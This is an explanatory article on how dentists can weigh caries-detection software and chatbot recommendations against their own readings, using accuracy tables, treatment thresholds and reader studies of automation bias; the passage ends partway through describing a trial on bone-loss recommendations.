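# When a dentist and an AI system disagree: following the AI, overriding it or asking a colleague

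## What dental AI recommends and how it can disagree with a dentist

Dental AI is software that analyses X-rays, scans or patient records to help dentists make clinical decisions. It is often used to find tooth decay (caries) on bitewings, the X-rays that show the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth and the surfaces where neighbouring teeth touch. Suppose a dentist reads a patient's bitewing and sees only healthy teeth. The software then outlines a spot on the side of one molar, where it meets the next tooth, and labels it decay. The patient has no pain, and the neighbouring tooth hides the spot from view. Drilling into a healthy tooth destroys tissue that will not grow back, while leaving real decay alone may let it spread until the tooth needs a filling. The dentist can follow the software, override it, or ask someone else before deciding.

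### From X-ray to outline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) described the steps one such product, Overjet Caries Assist, follows when it cleared the software for sale. The software resizes the image, checks that it is a bitewing or a periapical (an X-ray that shows whole teeth down to the root tips), and skips anything else. One model identifies the teeth, and three others together trace the areas that look like decay. The software then assigns each traced area to the tooth it overlaps and draws it on the original X-ray, where the dentist can hide, edit or add to it.

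The models are neural networks that developers train on X-rays dentists have already marked up. A network produces a score rather than a yes or no, and the outline is based on that score. The program in *Deep learning for early dental caries detection in bitewing radiographs* (2021) gives every pixel a probability of decay and counts a pixel as decayed if that probability is above 0.55. Its developers tried every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99 and kept the one at which the program agreed best with experts.

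Changing the cut-off score for marking a lesion changes which mistakes the software makes. Alsolamy, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection, Localization, and Severity Assessment of Proximal Dental Caries*, tested one network at three cut-offs. At 0.001 it returned more marks, sometimes several around the same lesion, and more false alarms. At 0.5 it raised fewer false alarms but missed real lesions. They chose 0.25, where 84% of its marks matched the experts' and it found 86% of the lesions the experts had marked. A lesion that scores 0.4 is outlined at a cut-off of 0.25 but not at 0.5, so whether the software's marks match the dentist's reading can depend on a setting the dentist may never see.

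Researchers disagree about whether it is better to risk missing decay or to risk false alarms. *The ADEPT study* (2021), which tested software that helps dentists find early decay, argues for catching much more of it even if false alarms increase, because the usual treatment is gentle, consisting of fluoride and advice on diet and cleaning. *Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2025) argues for avoiding false alarms even if more decay is missed, because treating decay is irreversible. The two papers seem to assume different treatments. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to fluoride but a good deal if it leads to drilling, so the sensible cut-off for marking a tooth depends on what the dentist would do about the mark. This is the idea behind a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm.

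### Findings, predictions and treatment suggestions

Here, an AI recommendation means any output that bears on a clinical decision, including findings, predictions and treatment suggestions. A finding, such as an outline on an X-ray, describes the tooth's current state, and someone could in principle check it by opening the tooth. Nobody can check a prediction, such as whether a root canal treatment will succeed, on the day it is made, and nobody can ever check it if the dentist chooses a different treatment. A treatment suggestion, such as whether to place a filling or wait six months, depends on the facts and on judgments about cost, risk and what the patient wants.

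Dentists use AI more for findings than for treatment recommendations. In a survey by the American Dental Association's Health Policy Institute, *Dentists Use AI to Make Appointments More Efficient* (2026), 22.8% of responding US dentists used AI for imaging and diagnostics. Fewer than 5% used it for treatment recommendations, and 82.6% had no plans to do so. University of Queensland (2025) researchers ask readers to imagine orthodontic plans with predictable results, and root canals and implants that succeed more often because AI fits the approach to the patient's risk profile.

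General chatbots such as ChatGPT will answer any kind of question, including what to do about a tooth. Image software cleared by a regulator has a much narrower use. The FDA cleared Overjet's product for two types of X-ray, in patients aged 12 or over with permanent teeth. The company warns that it cannot guarantee results on low-resolution images or images from sensors it has not tested, and that loading an X-ray the wrong way round will produce wrong tooth numbers and wrong predictions. In the FDA (2025) clearance of its panoramic X-ray software, Pearl, another manufacturer, names false positives and false negatives as the main hazards and tells dentists not to rely on the software alone to make or confirm a diagnosis.

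A dentist who disagrees with a cleared dental AI product can look up how often it errs. A general chatbot usually has no comparable figures for the dental question, and the oral radiologist Ashley Madern warns in *Beyond the Apex* that general-purpose systems can produce unsupported conclusions and made-up citations. But clearance does not require manufacturers to show that patients end up better off. Madern also points out that manufacturers bring most dental imaging products to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an earlier product. Most of the performance data comes from the manufacturers themselves.

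### Counting right and wrong marks

The usual accuracy measures are all calculated from one table of four counts. In *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs*, Giannakopoulos, Kavadella and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program called Diagnocat on 100 bitewings from a university clinic in Cyprus. The program gives each finding a probability, and the researchers counted anything at 50% or above as decay. They then compared the results for each tooth surface with the findings two experienced faculty members had agreed on.

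| | Experts: decay | Experts: no decay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software: decay** | 141 | 77 | 218 |
| **Software: no decay** | 52 | 1,270 | 1,322 |
| **Total** | 193 | 1,347 | 1,540 |

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased surfaces that the software flagged: 141 of 193, or 73.1%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy surfaces that it left alone: 1,270 of 1,347, or 94.3%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged surfaces that really were diseased: 141 of 218, or 64.7%.
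- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged surfaces that really were healthy: 1,270 of 1,322, or 96.1%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value: 2 × 0.731 × 0.647 ÷ (0.731 + 0.647), or 0.69.

Manufacturers and researchers often quote overall accuracy, here 91.6%, which makes the software look better than it is. Because 87.5% of the surfaces on these X-rays were healthy, a program that never flagged anything would have been 87.5% accurate. The F1 score avoids this problem by leaving correctly unflagged surfaces out of the calculation.

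For a dentist looking at an outline on the screen, the most useful of these numbers is the positive predictive value, the share of the AI's marks that the experts accepted. In this sample they rejected about one mark in three. The positive predictive value can be mediocre even when the other measures are excellent. *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection* (Kayali, Golkari and Mathur, 2026) reviewed the field and found that nearly all of the research concentrates on how much more decay AI detects, with little attention to whether it detects too much and leads to unnecessary treatment.

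### Stages of decay and the experts who judge them

Decay between teeth starts in the enamel, the hard outer layer, and works inwards through the softer dentine towards the nerve. Dentists grade it on an X-ray by whether the dark area reaches only the enamel, the outer dentine or the inner dentine. The boundary between enamel and dentine matters most for treatment. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (2026), once decay has crossed it, the surface has probably broken down into a cavity, and dentists typically recommend drilling and filling. Before that point, a dentist can try to halt the decay without drilling. These early lesions are also the faintest on an X-ray, and examiners' readings of them vary widely.

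That variation complicates scoring the software, because the answer key, or reference standard, also comes from experts reading X-rays. For Overjet's tests, three dentists labelled the images and an oral radiologist settled their disagreements. When Pearl tested Second Opinion CC, its product for outlining decay, it counted a lesion as real if at least three of four experts marked it (FDA, 2025). Nobody opened the teeth to check in either case. *Developing the Benchmark* (2024) contrasts this with other medical imaging, particularly for cancer, where developers can train AI on findings confirmed by laboratory tests of tissue samples.

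The Cyprus study shows how uncertain an answer key can be. Before meeting to reconcile their readings, its two experts disagreed on 62 of the 1,540 surfaces. That is only 4%, and their agreement was very high by the usual statistical standards, but most of the surfaces were plainly healthy. Of the 216 surfaces that at least one expert called decayed, they disagreed on 29%. A different pair of experts might well have produced a somewhat different key, and so a different accuracy score for the same software.

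When a study reports that the AI was wrong, it often means that the AI disagreed with a panel of experts. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026) ask readers to interpret the accuracy figures this way in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, an Amsterdam study with a panel of three dental radiologists. Some of the 77 false alarms in the table may be real decay that both experts missed, and some of the 141 hits may be shared mistakes, since networks learn from labels supplied by people like the experts. Madern adds that if the people who label the training images disagree or follow different diagnostic philosophies, those biases end up in the software, and a dentist who often disagrees with a product may be disagreeing with someone else's diagnostic habits. Still, two careful specialists who discuss their differences are probably right more often than either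 alone, and they are the best check most studies have.

### Four kinds of disagreement

A dentist can disagree with an AI system only after forming a separate opinion, and the order of reading affects whether that happens. Pearl designed Second Opinion CC as a second reader, which means that the dentist reads the X-ray first and then looks at the AI's marks. Overjet's product is a concurrent reader, which shows the marks while the dentist reads the X-ray. A dentist who sees the marks from the start may never form a separate opinion.

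The simplest disagreement is the one in the opening example, where only the AI flags a lesion. The risk then is treating a healthy tooth. Sometimes the dentist instead sees decay where the software marks nothing. An unmarked surface is harder to interpret than a marked one, because the score may have fallen just short of the cut-off or the software may not have assessed the spot at all. Overjet, for instance, trained its product to make no prediction where teeth overlap heavily, unless the dark area is still distinct.

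Some AI products more often mark decay that a dentist doesn't see, while others more often leave unmarked decay that a dentist does see. If the expert panel stands in for the dentist, Diagnocat marked 77 surfaces in the Cyprus study that the experts thought healthy and left unmarked 52 that they thought decayed. That makes 129 disagreements on 100 X-rays, or more than one per image on average. In the Amsterdam study, dentalXrai Pro's disagreements with the panel mostly went the other way. It found 55% of the panel's lesions and left 99% of the healthy surfaces unmarked, which works out at nearly 70 missed lesions and two or three false alarms.

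The dentist and the AI can also agree that there is decay but differ on how deep it goes, which can determine whether the tooth is monitored or filled. This disagreement can arise only with products that grade depth. Diagnocat labels lesions as enamel or dentine, but dentalXrai Pro only marks where they are, so in Amsterdam a member of the panel had to grade the marked lesions by hand.

Finally, the dentist and the AI may agree on the finding but differ on what to do about it. The Amsterdam panel's decisions show how much treatment choices can vary. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues recorded the treatment that the panel chose for each of 369 surfaces. It chose to monitor 87 of the 96 enamel lesions and to fill all four that had reached the inner dentine. Its choices were more divided for the 52 lesions in the outer dentine, of which it chose to fill 35 and monitor 17. The same three radiologists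 made all these decisions from X-rays alone, with no information about symptoms or the patient's risk of further decay. Adding that information increases the scope for reasonable disagreement. Neither another look at the X-ray nor a more accurate AI will settle this kind of disagreement, because the dentist and the AI already agree on what the X-ray shows.

### Follow, override or escalate

A dentist can follow the AI in two ways. The dentist may look again at the outlined spot, see a faint shadow and change their mind, or may still see nothing and accept the mark because it came from the AI. The second is deference, and most of the argument is about that. Overriding means deciding against the recommendation after considering it, so a dentist who clicks past the outline without looking has not overridden the AI. Escalating means bringing in another person, such as a colleague, a specialist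 or a panel, before deciding.

Many practices leave the choice to the individual. The Dental Defence Union, which provides legal defence and indemnity to UK dental professionals, surveyed 242 of them. The trade site GDPUK published the results in November as *More than half of dental professionals using AI despite concerns* (2026). Only 11.3%, about 27 people, used clinical decision support such as AI-assisted radiography. Chatbots were the most common tools among those who used AI. Of those who answered a question about workplace rules, 58.2% had no restrictions or guidance on AI. Another 27.7% could use only tools their employer provided or had a policy listing acceptable ones. Such rules cover which software a dentist may use, but not what to do when its output contradicts their judgment.

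## How likely each side is to be right when they disagree

When a dentist and an AI system disagree, the side with the better overall accuracy is right more often. This is because they are both right or both wrong whenever they agree about a surface, so any gap in overall accuracy comes entirely from their disagreements. But sometimes the AI flags a surface that the dentist thinks is healthy, and sometimes the dentist flags a surface that the AI leaves unmarked. The more accurate side can be right in most disagreements overall and still be wrong in most of those in one direction.

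### Counting the outcomes

Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues tested six general dentists and the software dentalXrai Pro on the same X-rays. The dentists, reading without AI, had a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.92. The software had a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.99. This worked example uses those rates for a dentist and an AI system reading the same 10,000 tooth surfaces, of which 1,000 (10%) are decayed. We assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to miss a lesion the dentist missed than any other lesion.

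The AI finds 550 of the 1,000 lesions, and the dentist misses 154 (28%) of those. On the 9,000 healthy surfaces the AI raises 90 false alarms, and the dentist correctly judges 83 (92%) of those surfaces healthy. That makes 237 surfaces that only the AI flags, of which 154, or 65%, are decayed. The same calculation for the dentist gives 1,037 surfaces that only the dentist flags, of which 324, or 31%, are decayed.

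Decay was much more common on the Amsterdam X-rays because the researchers had picked images with plenty of early lesions. The panel found it on 152 of 369 surfaces, or 41%. The right half of the table shows the same calculation at that rate.

| Who flags the surface | Decayed (10% rate) | Healthy (10% rate) | Share decayed | Decayed (41% rate) | Healthy (41% rate) | Share decayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
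| Both | 396 | 7 | 98% | 1,624 | 5 | 99.7% |
| Only the AI | 154 | 83 | 65% | 631 | 54 | 92% |
| Only the dentist | 324 | 713 | 31% | 1,328 | 467 | 74% |
| Neither | 126 | 8,197 | 1.5% | 517 | 5,374 | 9% |

At the 10% rate, the AI is more accurate overall (94.6% against 90.0%) and more likely to be right when the two disagree, whichever of them flags the surface. At the 41% rate, the dentist is more accurate overall (84% against 81%). But 92% of the surfaces that only the AI flags are decayed, so a dentist who overrode those flags because of better overall accuracy would usually be wrong.

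The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the chance of decay divided by the chance of no decay. For a surface that only the AI flags:

odds of decay = p/(1 − p) × Se(AI)/(1 − Sp(AI)) × (1 − Se(dentist))/Sp(dentist)

Here p is the share of surfaces that are decayed, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. With the Amsterdam figures, when only the AI marks a surface, its mark multiplies the odds of decay by 0.55/0.01, or 55, and the dentist's negative finding multiplies them by 0.28/0.92, or about 0.3. Together they multiply the odds by about 17. When only the dentist flags a surface, the dentist's finding multiplies the odds by 9 and the missing AI mark multiplies them by 0.45, for a combined factor of about 4. This AI very rarely raises a false alarm but misses nearly half of all lesions, so a mark from it is strong evidence and a missing mark is weak evidence.

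Which side is more likely to be right depends as much on how common decay is as on how accurate each side is. When only this AI marks a surface as decayed, it is more likely right than wrong if decay affects more than about 6% of surfaces. When only this dentist finds decay, the threshold is about 20%. Whichever side sees a lesion is therefore probably right in a mouth full of decay and probably wrong in a mouth with almost none.

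The 65% is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the AI's specificity, which had a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.00 in the Amsterdam study. If the specificity is 0.96, the AI raises four times as many false alarms, and the share of marks made only by the AI that are real falls to 32%.

### When both sides make the same mistake

It is convenient to assume that the dentist and the AI make errors independently, but they probably don't. Neighbouring teeth often overlap on a bitewing, and the overlap can hide a lesion from both the dentist and the software. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues kept some overlapping surfaces in their test and think this may have made early lesions harder to detect reliably. Some harmless features also resemble decay, such as the dark band that X-rays often show at the neck of a healthy tooth.

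Suppose the dentist and the AI are each as accurate as in the 10% example but tend to miss the same lesions. The dentist now finds half of the 154 lesions that only the AI found before, but misses 77 others that the AI also misses. The AI alone now flags 77 real lesions and the same 83 false alarms, so the share of these flags that are real drops from 65% to 48%. The number of lesions that both miss rises from 126 to 203.

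Shared false alarms have the opposite effect on a disagreement, making the AI's lone marks more likely to be real. If misleading shadows also fool the dentist in half of the 83 cases where the AI would otherwise have raised a false alarm alone, about 41 lone false alarms remain, and 79% of the AI's lone marks are real. But surfaces that both flag are then decayed 89% of the time instead of 98%, so a dentist who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident.

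The main tables in the Amsterdam study score the dentists and the software separately, so they do not show how often both erred on the same surface. A study of gum disease offers some evidence on shared errors. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu (2026) had two specialists and three chatbots classify 105 patients. The specialists initially disagreed with each other about 12 patients. Each chatbot matched the final classification for 11 or 12 of them, so the chatbots rarely erred on the patients the specialists had disagreed about.

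Dentists can also make different errors from one another. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Periodontal Diagnosis*, Ji, George and colleagues (2026) gave 20 gum-disease cases to five dental school teachers, who tended to make mistakes on different questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of teachers scored between −0.07 and 0.35. But the chatbots in both studies worked only from written case summaries, so they never had to read a blurred or overlapping image, where a dentist and an image-reading AI are most likely to both be wrong.

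### How likely decay must be to justify treatment

Whether to treat a mark that has a 65% chance of being real also depends on the harm of treating a healthy tooth (H) and the benefit of treating a diseased one (B). If the probability of disease is p, treating has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The expected benefit is larger when p is above H/(H + B), the treatment threshold.

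For a filling, H is large because drilling is irreversible. If drilling a healthy tooth is twice as bad as filling a decayed one is good, the threshold is 2/3, or 67%. In the 10% example, the probability of decay is below that threshold when only the AI marks a lesion (65%) or only the dentist finds one (31%), but above it when both do (98%). If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold falls to 50%, and the AI's mark alone is enough to justify a filling. The ratio of harm to benefit depends on how the dentist and the patient weigh a needless filling against a delayed one, so an accuracy study can't supply it.

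For monitoring, H is small, consisting of some worry and perhaps an earlier return visit or an extra X-ray. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. In this example, a surface that the dentist thinks is healthy has about a 3% chance of decay, and a mark from the AI raises that to 65%. This is high enough to justify monitoring the surface but just short of the threshold used here for drilling. Monitoring also provides new evidence, since visible growth of the lesion by the next X-ray would largely settle the disagreement about the first X-ray.

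The chance that a disputed mark needs drilling is lower than the 65% chance that it is real decay, because much real decay does not need a filling. The Amsterdam panel assigned most of the 96 enamel lesions to monitoring and chose to fill only two. It chose to fill 41 of the 152 lesions of all depths, or 27%. If it would fill the same share of disputed lesions, a lone AI mark would have about an 18% chance of being a lesion the panel would fill. The real figure is probably lower, since the lesions a dentist overlooks are likely to be faint and shallow.

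Many disputes over enamel lesions therefore change no treatment. At most, they affect whether the dentist watches a surface closely or checks it again at the next routine visit. The stakes are higher when one of the two diagnoses is that the decay has reached the dentine.

### How accuracy varies by tool and condition

An AI can be more accurate than the dentist overall and still be wrong about most of the lesions that only it flags. Giannakopoulos and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 94.3% for another product, Diagnocat. If Diagnocat replaces dentalXrai Pro in the 10% example and the dentist stays the same, the AI is still more accurate overall, at 92% against the dentist's 90%. But only 30% of the lesions that only Diagnocat flags are real, compared with 65% for dentalXrai Pro. Diagnocat finds more of the decay but raises nearly six times as many false alarms.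 The comparison is rough because the two studies used different X-rays and different experts.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues worked backwards through the clinic's records from a fixed date until they had 100 bitewings that met their criteria. This makes their results more useful for ordinary practice than if they had picked interesting cases. Decay turned up on 12.5% of surfaces, close to the 10% in the example. But they left out X-rays with overlapping contacts, extensive metal restorations or bad angles, and all X-rays of children's teeth, so everyday images are probably harder for the software.

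Diagnocat's sensitivity was nearly the same for enamel lesions (73.3%) and dentine lesions (72.8%). Its reported positive predictive values were much lower for each depth (42.0% for enamel and 39.2% for dentine) than for decay of any depth (64.7%). The two lower figures appear to result from a counting error. The tables behind them contain 347 marks, but the software marked only 218 surfaces. The surplus of 129 equals the 77 false alarms plus the 52 missed lesions, which suggests that the researchers counted every false alarm at both depths and counted misses as marks. The 64.7% figure (confidence interval 57.7% to 71.5%) does not have this problem.

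The same software did less well in a small Polish study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software in Intraoral, Panoramic, and CBCT Imaging* (Czyż, Różyło-Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026) compared Diagnocat with one experienced radiologist and counted every kind of abnormality, not only decay. On 15 X-rays taken inside the mouth, sensitivity was 0.79 and specificity 0.59. With those figures, a mark from the software only doubles the odds of disease, whereas the Cyprus figures imply that it multiplies them by about 13. The specificity may be far from the true value, because the calculation included only the healthy sites that the radiologist had charted. Even so, a dentist could not safely apply the Cyprus figures to other findings.

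#### Jaw tumours

An AI system can be fairly accurate overall and still do very badly on one condition. Yesil (2026), in *AI Failed to Detect Jaw Tumors in Radiographs*, describes a study in *BMC Oral Health* in which researchers trained a model to classify jaw lesions on panoramic X-rays as abscesses, cysts or tumours. The correct diagnoses came from laboratory examination of tissue, a more reliable standard than the expert readings used in the decay studies. The model was 96.4% accurate on its training images and 71.1% accurate on 90 new cases. Of the new cases, it recognised 87.5% of the abscesses, 72.5% of the cysts and none of the tumours.

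Those percentages fit a test set of 40 abscesses, 40 cysts and 10 tumours. With only ten tumours, a model that could recognise a quarter of all tumours would still miss all ten about 6% of the time. The tested model could assign only three labels, so it must have called every tumour an abscess or a cyst. A second model, which the researchers built to outline lesions, located 60% of the tumours but labelled only 30% of them correctly.

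When a tool that never reports tumours reports something else, the odds formula multiplies the odds of a tumour by 1, leaving them unchanged. The tool's answer therefore gives a dentist who suspects a tumour no reason to change their mind, but the dentist couldn't tell this from the 71.1% figure. Yesil blames the missed tumours on a shortage of tumours in the training data. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for the detection and diagnosis of oral and maxillofacial lesions* adds that some tumours look like cysts on an X-ray, so finding a lesion is much easier than naming it. Training choices can also matter a great deal. In an early experiment for *Deep Learning-Assisted Localization of Cystic Lesions and Benign Tumors*, sensitivity for one type of cyst was 53% when the training outlines left out the attached tooth and 87% when they included it.

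#### Chatbots and gum disease

Dentists classify periodontitis, the form of gum disease that destroys the bone around the teeth, by its severity (stages I to IV), its speed (grades A to C) and how many teeth it affects. In July 2026 Kızıltoprak and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to classify 105 patients with advanced disease, three times each. ChatGPT's most common answer matched the specialists' classification on all three measures in 99.0% of patients, Gemini's in 95.2% and Claude's in 85.7%. The two specialists had agreed with each other in 88.6% of patients before discussing their differences. But the chatbots had an easier job, because clinicians had already taken the measurements and read the X-rays, leaving them only to apply the classification rules.

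Whenever a chatbot chose the wrong stage, it chose one that was too low. In 14 patients the gum had detached from the tooth by 5 or 6 mm, enough for stage III, while the X-ray showed less bone loss than is usual at that stage. The staging rules give priority to the detachment, but Claude, Gemini or both chose a lower stage. If one of these chatbots gives such a patient a lower stage than the dentist does, the dentist is probably right. The study is much less informative about cases where the chatbot gives the higher stage, because it included no patients with stage I or II disease, whose stage a chatbot might have overstated.

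Asking the chatbot again catches some errors. When Claude's three answers about a patient's stage split two to one, the majority was wrong in 7 of 12 patients, compared with 7 of 92 when all three agreed. Asking again did not catch the seven errors in the second group, because Claude gave the same wrong answer each time.

Other tests gave the chatbots more to do. For *Periodontitis Risk Assessment and Prevention Planning*, researchers gave an earlier generation of models X-rays as well as records. Experts rated 87.8% of GPT's answers acceptable, 85.6% of Claude's and 59.4% of Gemini's, and traced the unacceptable parts to misread X-rays. Gemini consistently overestimated the risk, whereas it had underestimated the stage when working from summaries. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Periodontology*, GPT-5.2 agreed with clinicians better on stage than on grade. Kızıltoprak and colleagues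 found that chatbots did better on grade, and suspect this was because their summaries supplied the main factors that determine grade, already sorted into categories.

Which side is more likely to be right also depends on the dentist. Ji and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, by now a very old model, and five teachers. The model got 63.3% of its answers right and the teachers averaged 75%, but their individual scores ranged from 58% to 88%. Two teachers clearly outperformed the model and two scored slightly below it, so the average is a poor estimate of any one teacher's accuracy.

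Treatment plans leave more room for dangerous mistakes than classification does. The Jerusalem Post's *High rate of AI errors in Israeli study* reports on research led by the periodontist Yaniv Mayer and published in the *Journal of Clinical Periodontology*. Mayer's team gave 30 simulated cases to 11 AI systems, and six periodontists scored the answers without knowing which system had written them. Depending on the system, between one and 14 of the 30 answers (3.3% to 46.7%) could have led to a dangerous decision. The systems differed most on emergencies and complex cases. When a dentist and an AI disagree about a treatment plan, the dentist's starting assumption about who is right should therefore depend on which system it is, and even the lowest rate is reason to check.

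### What a dentist would need to know about a tool

To do the calculation for a real patient, a dentist would need the tool's sensitivity and specificity on that type of X-ray, at the practice's cut-off and preferably for that depth of lesion. They would also need their own sensitivity and specificity, a rough idea of how common decay is in similar patients, and an estimate of how often they and the tool make the same mistake. Averages for the whole field are a poor substitute. *From remote screening to precision prevention* cites a pooled sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.93 from an overview of 116 systematic reviews, but those numbers mix many tools, image types and diseases.

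Some vendors supply more of this information than others. FDA clearance summaries contain test results for some products, but independent evidence can be hard to find. Researchers repeatedly emailed ten companies about their products for the 2025 review *Concerns regarding deployment of AI-based applications in dentistry*. Only the developer of CephX replied, and it offered a free trial instead of the full access they needed. The review listed ten peer-reviewed papers on Diagnocat but none on Overjet or Videa.AI, both of which had FDA clearance.

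A product can be widely studied without any evidence on how well it detects decay. Another 2025 review, *FDA-Approved AI Solutions in Dental Imaging*, found 35 publications on Relu Creator, among the most studied of the cleared products, 30 of which tested its accuracy or reliability. But Relu Creator traces anatomy on 3D scans, so this research doesn't help a dentist judge a disputed outline on a bitewing.

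Diagnocat's manufacturer did not specify a cut-off when Czyż and colleagues asked which one it recommended, so they used 50%. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues want regulators or the profession to agree on a common set of test images and require every developer to publish a performance profile based on it. They also want the software to show the confidence level at each point in the image. A dentist could then give less weight to a mark that barely passed the cut-off than to one that passed it easily, which is not possible with a single average figure for the product.

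## How dentists react when the AI contradicts them

An AI system's marks can change what a dentist sees and how sure they feel, sometimes before they notice any disagreement. The dentist's opinion is therefore not always separate from the AI's, although comparing their accuracy assumes that it is. In one recent experiment, experienced dentists found less decay with AI than without it, while in another, inexperienced dentists found much more with it.

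### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. In dentistry, it can lead a dentist to diagnose decay because the software outlined a harmless shadow, or to pass over a real lesion because the software left it unmarked. The second error is harder to catch because, without a mark on the screen, the dentist may never realise there was anything to disagree about.

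Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject a machine's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than they are. For example, a dentist who sees the software mark the dark band at the neck of a healthy tooth as decay may dismiss its next few marks too, although most of them are correct. Everyday use can encourage this, because some false alarms are obvious, while a correct mark on a very faint lesion may look like another false alarm to a dentist who can't see the lesion.

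Anchoring means settling on the first answer and adjusting too little afterwards. *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making* (2022), a paper on inexperienced dental clinicians, warns that a clinician may fix on the AI's diagnosis and consider nothing else. It also warns of confirmation bias, in which a clinician who already suspects a diagnosis may stop looking for alternatives once the AI agrees. The anchor is probably whichever answer comes first, so the same dentist could seem stubborn when the software shows its marks after the dentist has reached a diagnosis, but gullible when it shows them from the start.

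A dentist who changes their mind after seeing an AI recommendation may be correcting a mistake or making one, so the change alone doesn't show bias. To tell which, researchers have to know whether the AI was right each time. Average accuracy can hide both effects, because the extra lesions a dentist finds with correct marks can offset the mistakes caused by wrong ones. *AI-initiated second opinions* proposes never showing the dentist the AI's answer, to avoid both distrust and misplaced trust, but most products show it.

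### Eighteen readers in Amsterdam

Besides the six general dentists, Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues tested six final-year dental students and six dental radiologists. Each of the 18 graded all 369 tooth surfaces as healthy or as decayed to one of three depths, and rated their confidence in each grade from 0 (not at all sure) to 4 (definitely sure). At least four weeks later they graded the same X-rays again in a different order, this time with dentalXrai Pro's marks on them.

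| Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| General dentists | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Radiologists | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Software alone | – | 0.55 | – | 0.99 |

With AI, the average general dentist found about 12 fewer of the 152 lesions and raised about 11 fewer false alarms on the 217 healthy surfaces. The average radiologist also found about 12 fewer lesions but raised only six or seven fewer false alarms. Both groups moved towards the software's pattern of few false alarms and many missed lesions. The students' sensitivity was already close to the software's, so moving towards that pattern could not lower it much.

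Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues think that the readers anchored on the software's output and came to trust that unmarked surfaces were healthy. The researchers also suspect that the marks narrowed the readers' search. They cite an earlier randomised eye-tracking study in which dentists who saw AI marks spent less time looking at healthy teeth. That saves time if the software has marked everything important, but dentists may only glance at a lesion it missed.

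The radiologists, who had been the best readers without AI, seem to have resisted the software a little better than the general dentists, but their experience did not protect them completely. Sensitivity fell by eight points in both groups. Because the radiologists had started further above the software, this drop took them about a third of the way towards its sensitivity, while it took the general dentists nearly half of the way.

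Finding fewer lesions can be acceptable if there are also fewer false alarms. If only 10% of surfaces were decayed, the same changes in the general dentists' rates would lead them to miss eight more lesions and raise 45 fewer false alarms per 1,000 surfaces. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues count the higher specificity as a benefit because it makes needless fillings less likely. The lost sensitivity would matter more for a radiologist whom a colleague has asked to look for early decay.

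Without AI, all three groups were more confident in their correct grades than in their wrong ones. With AI, they became more confident in both, and the gap narrowed among the students and general dentists but remained clearer among the radiologists. Dentists may rely on doubt to know when to look again or ask someone, and doubt seems to become a poorer guide once they can see the AI's marks. The readers also finished an average of 12.3 minutes sooner with AI.

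#### How much of the change came from the AI

The researchers' main test measured how close each grade came to the expert panel's, so it covered the depth of the decay as well as its presence. An odds ratio above 1 means a group came closer to the panel with AI. The students improved, with an odds ratio of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.45). The ratios for the general dentists (1.10, 0.92 to 1.36) and the radiologists (0.87, 0.73 to 1.05) did not differ reliably from 1.

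With only six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect on the experienced readers. The researchers estimated that it had a 94% chance of detecting an effect in the students, 70% in the radiologists and only 40% in the general dentists. The lack of a significant change is weak evidence that AI doesn't affect experienced dentists' accuracy. The falls in sensitivity are also uncertain. The confidence interval for the radiologists was 0.73 to 0.82 without AI and 0.63 to 0.78 with it.

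The order of the sessions is a more serious problem. All 18 read without AI first and with it second, and nobody read twice without AI, so some of the change may have come from repeating the task. A Danish trial shows that this can happen. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Education* (2025) describes how Schropp and colleagues randomly assigned 74 dental students to look for early decay with or without a program called AssistDent. In a second session, neither group used AI. The students who had never used it were still significantly better at recognising healthy surfaces than in the first session. Repetition might therefore explain some of the rise in specificity in Amsterdam.

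But the first Danish session also supports the Amsterdam findings, because it compared two groups at the same time. The students with AI agreed with the reference standard on more of the healthy surfaces (86% against 80%) but not on more of the decayed ones (42% against 48%, which could be chance). In both studies, AI made students better at recognising healthy teeth without helping them find more early decay. The evidence that experienced readers lost sensitivity comes from the Amsterdam study, which should be repeated with more dentists, half of them using the AI first.

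### A trial with wrong recommendations about bone loss

Gum disease can destroy the bone between the roots of a molar, leaving a furcation defect. *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026, *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*) describes a randomised trial of AI help with finding these defects on X-rays. The researchers recruited 60 dental school teachers and 62 students. They gave 41 people no AI help, showed 40 the AI's marks on the X-rays and gave 41 its recommendations as written descriptions.

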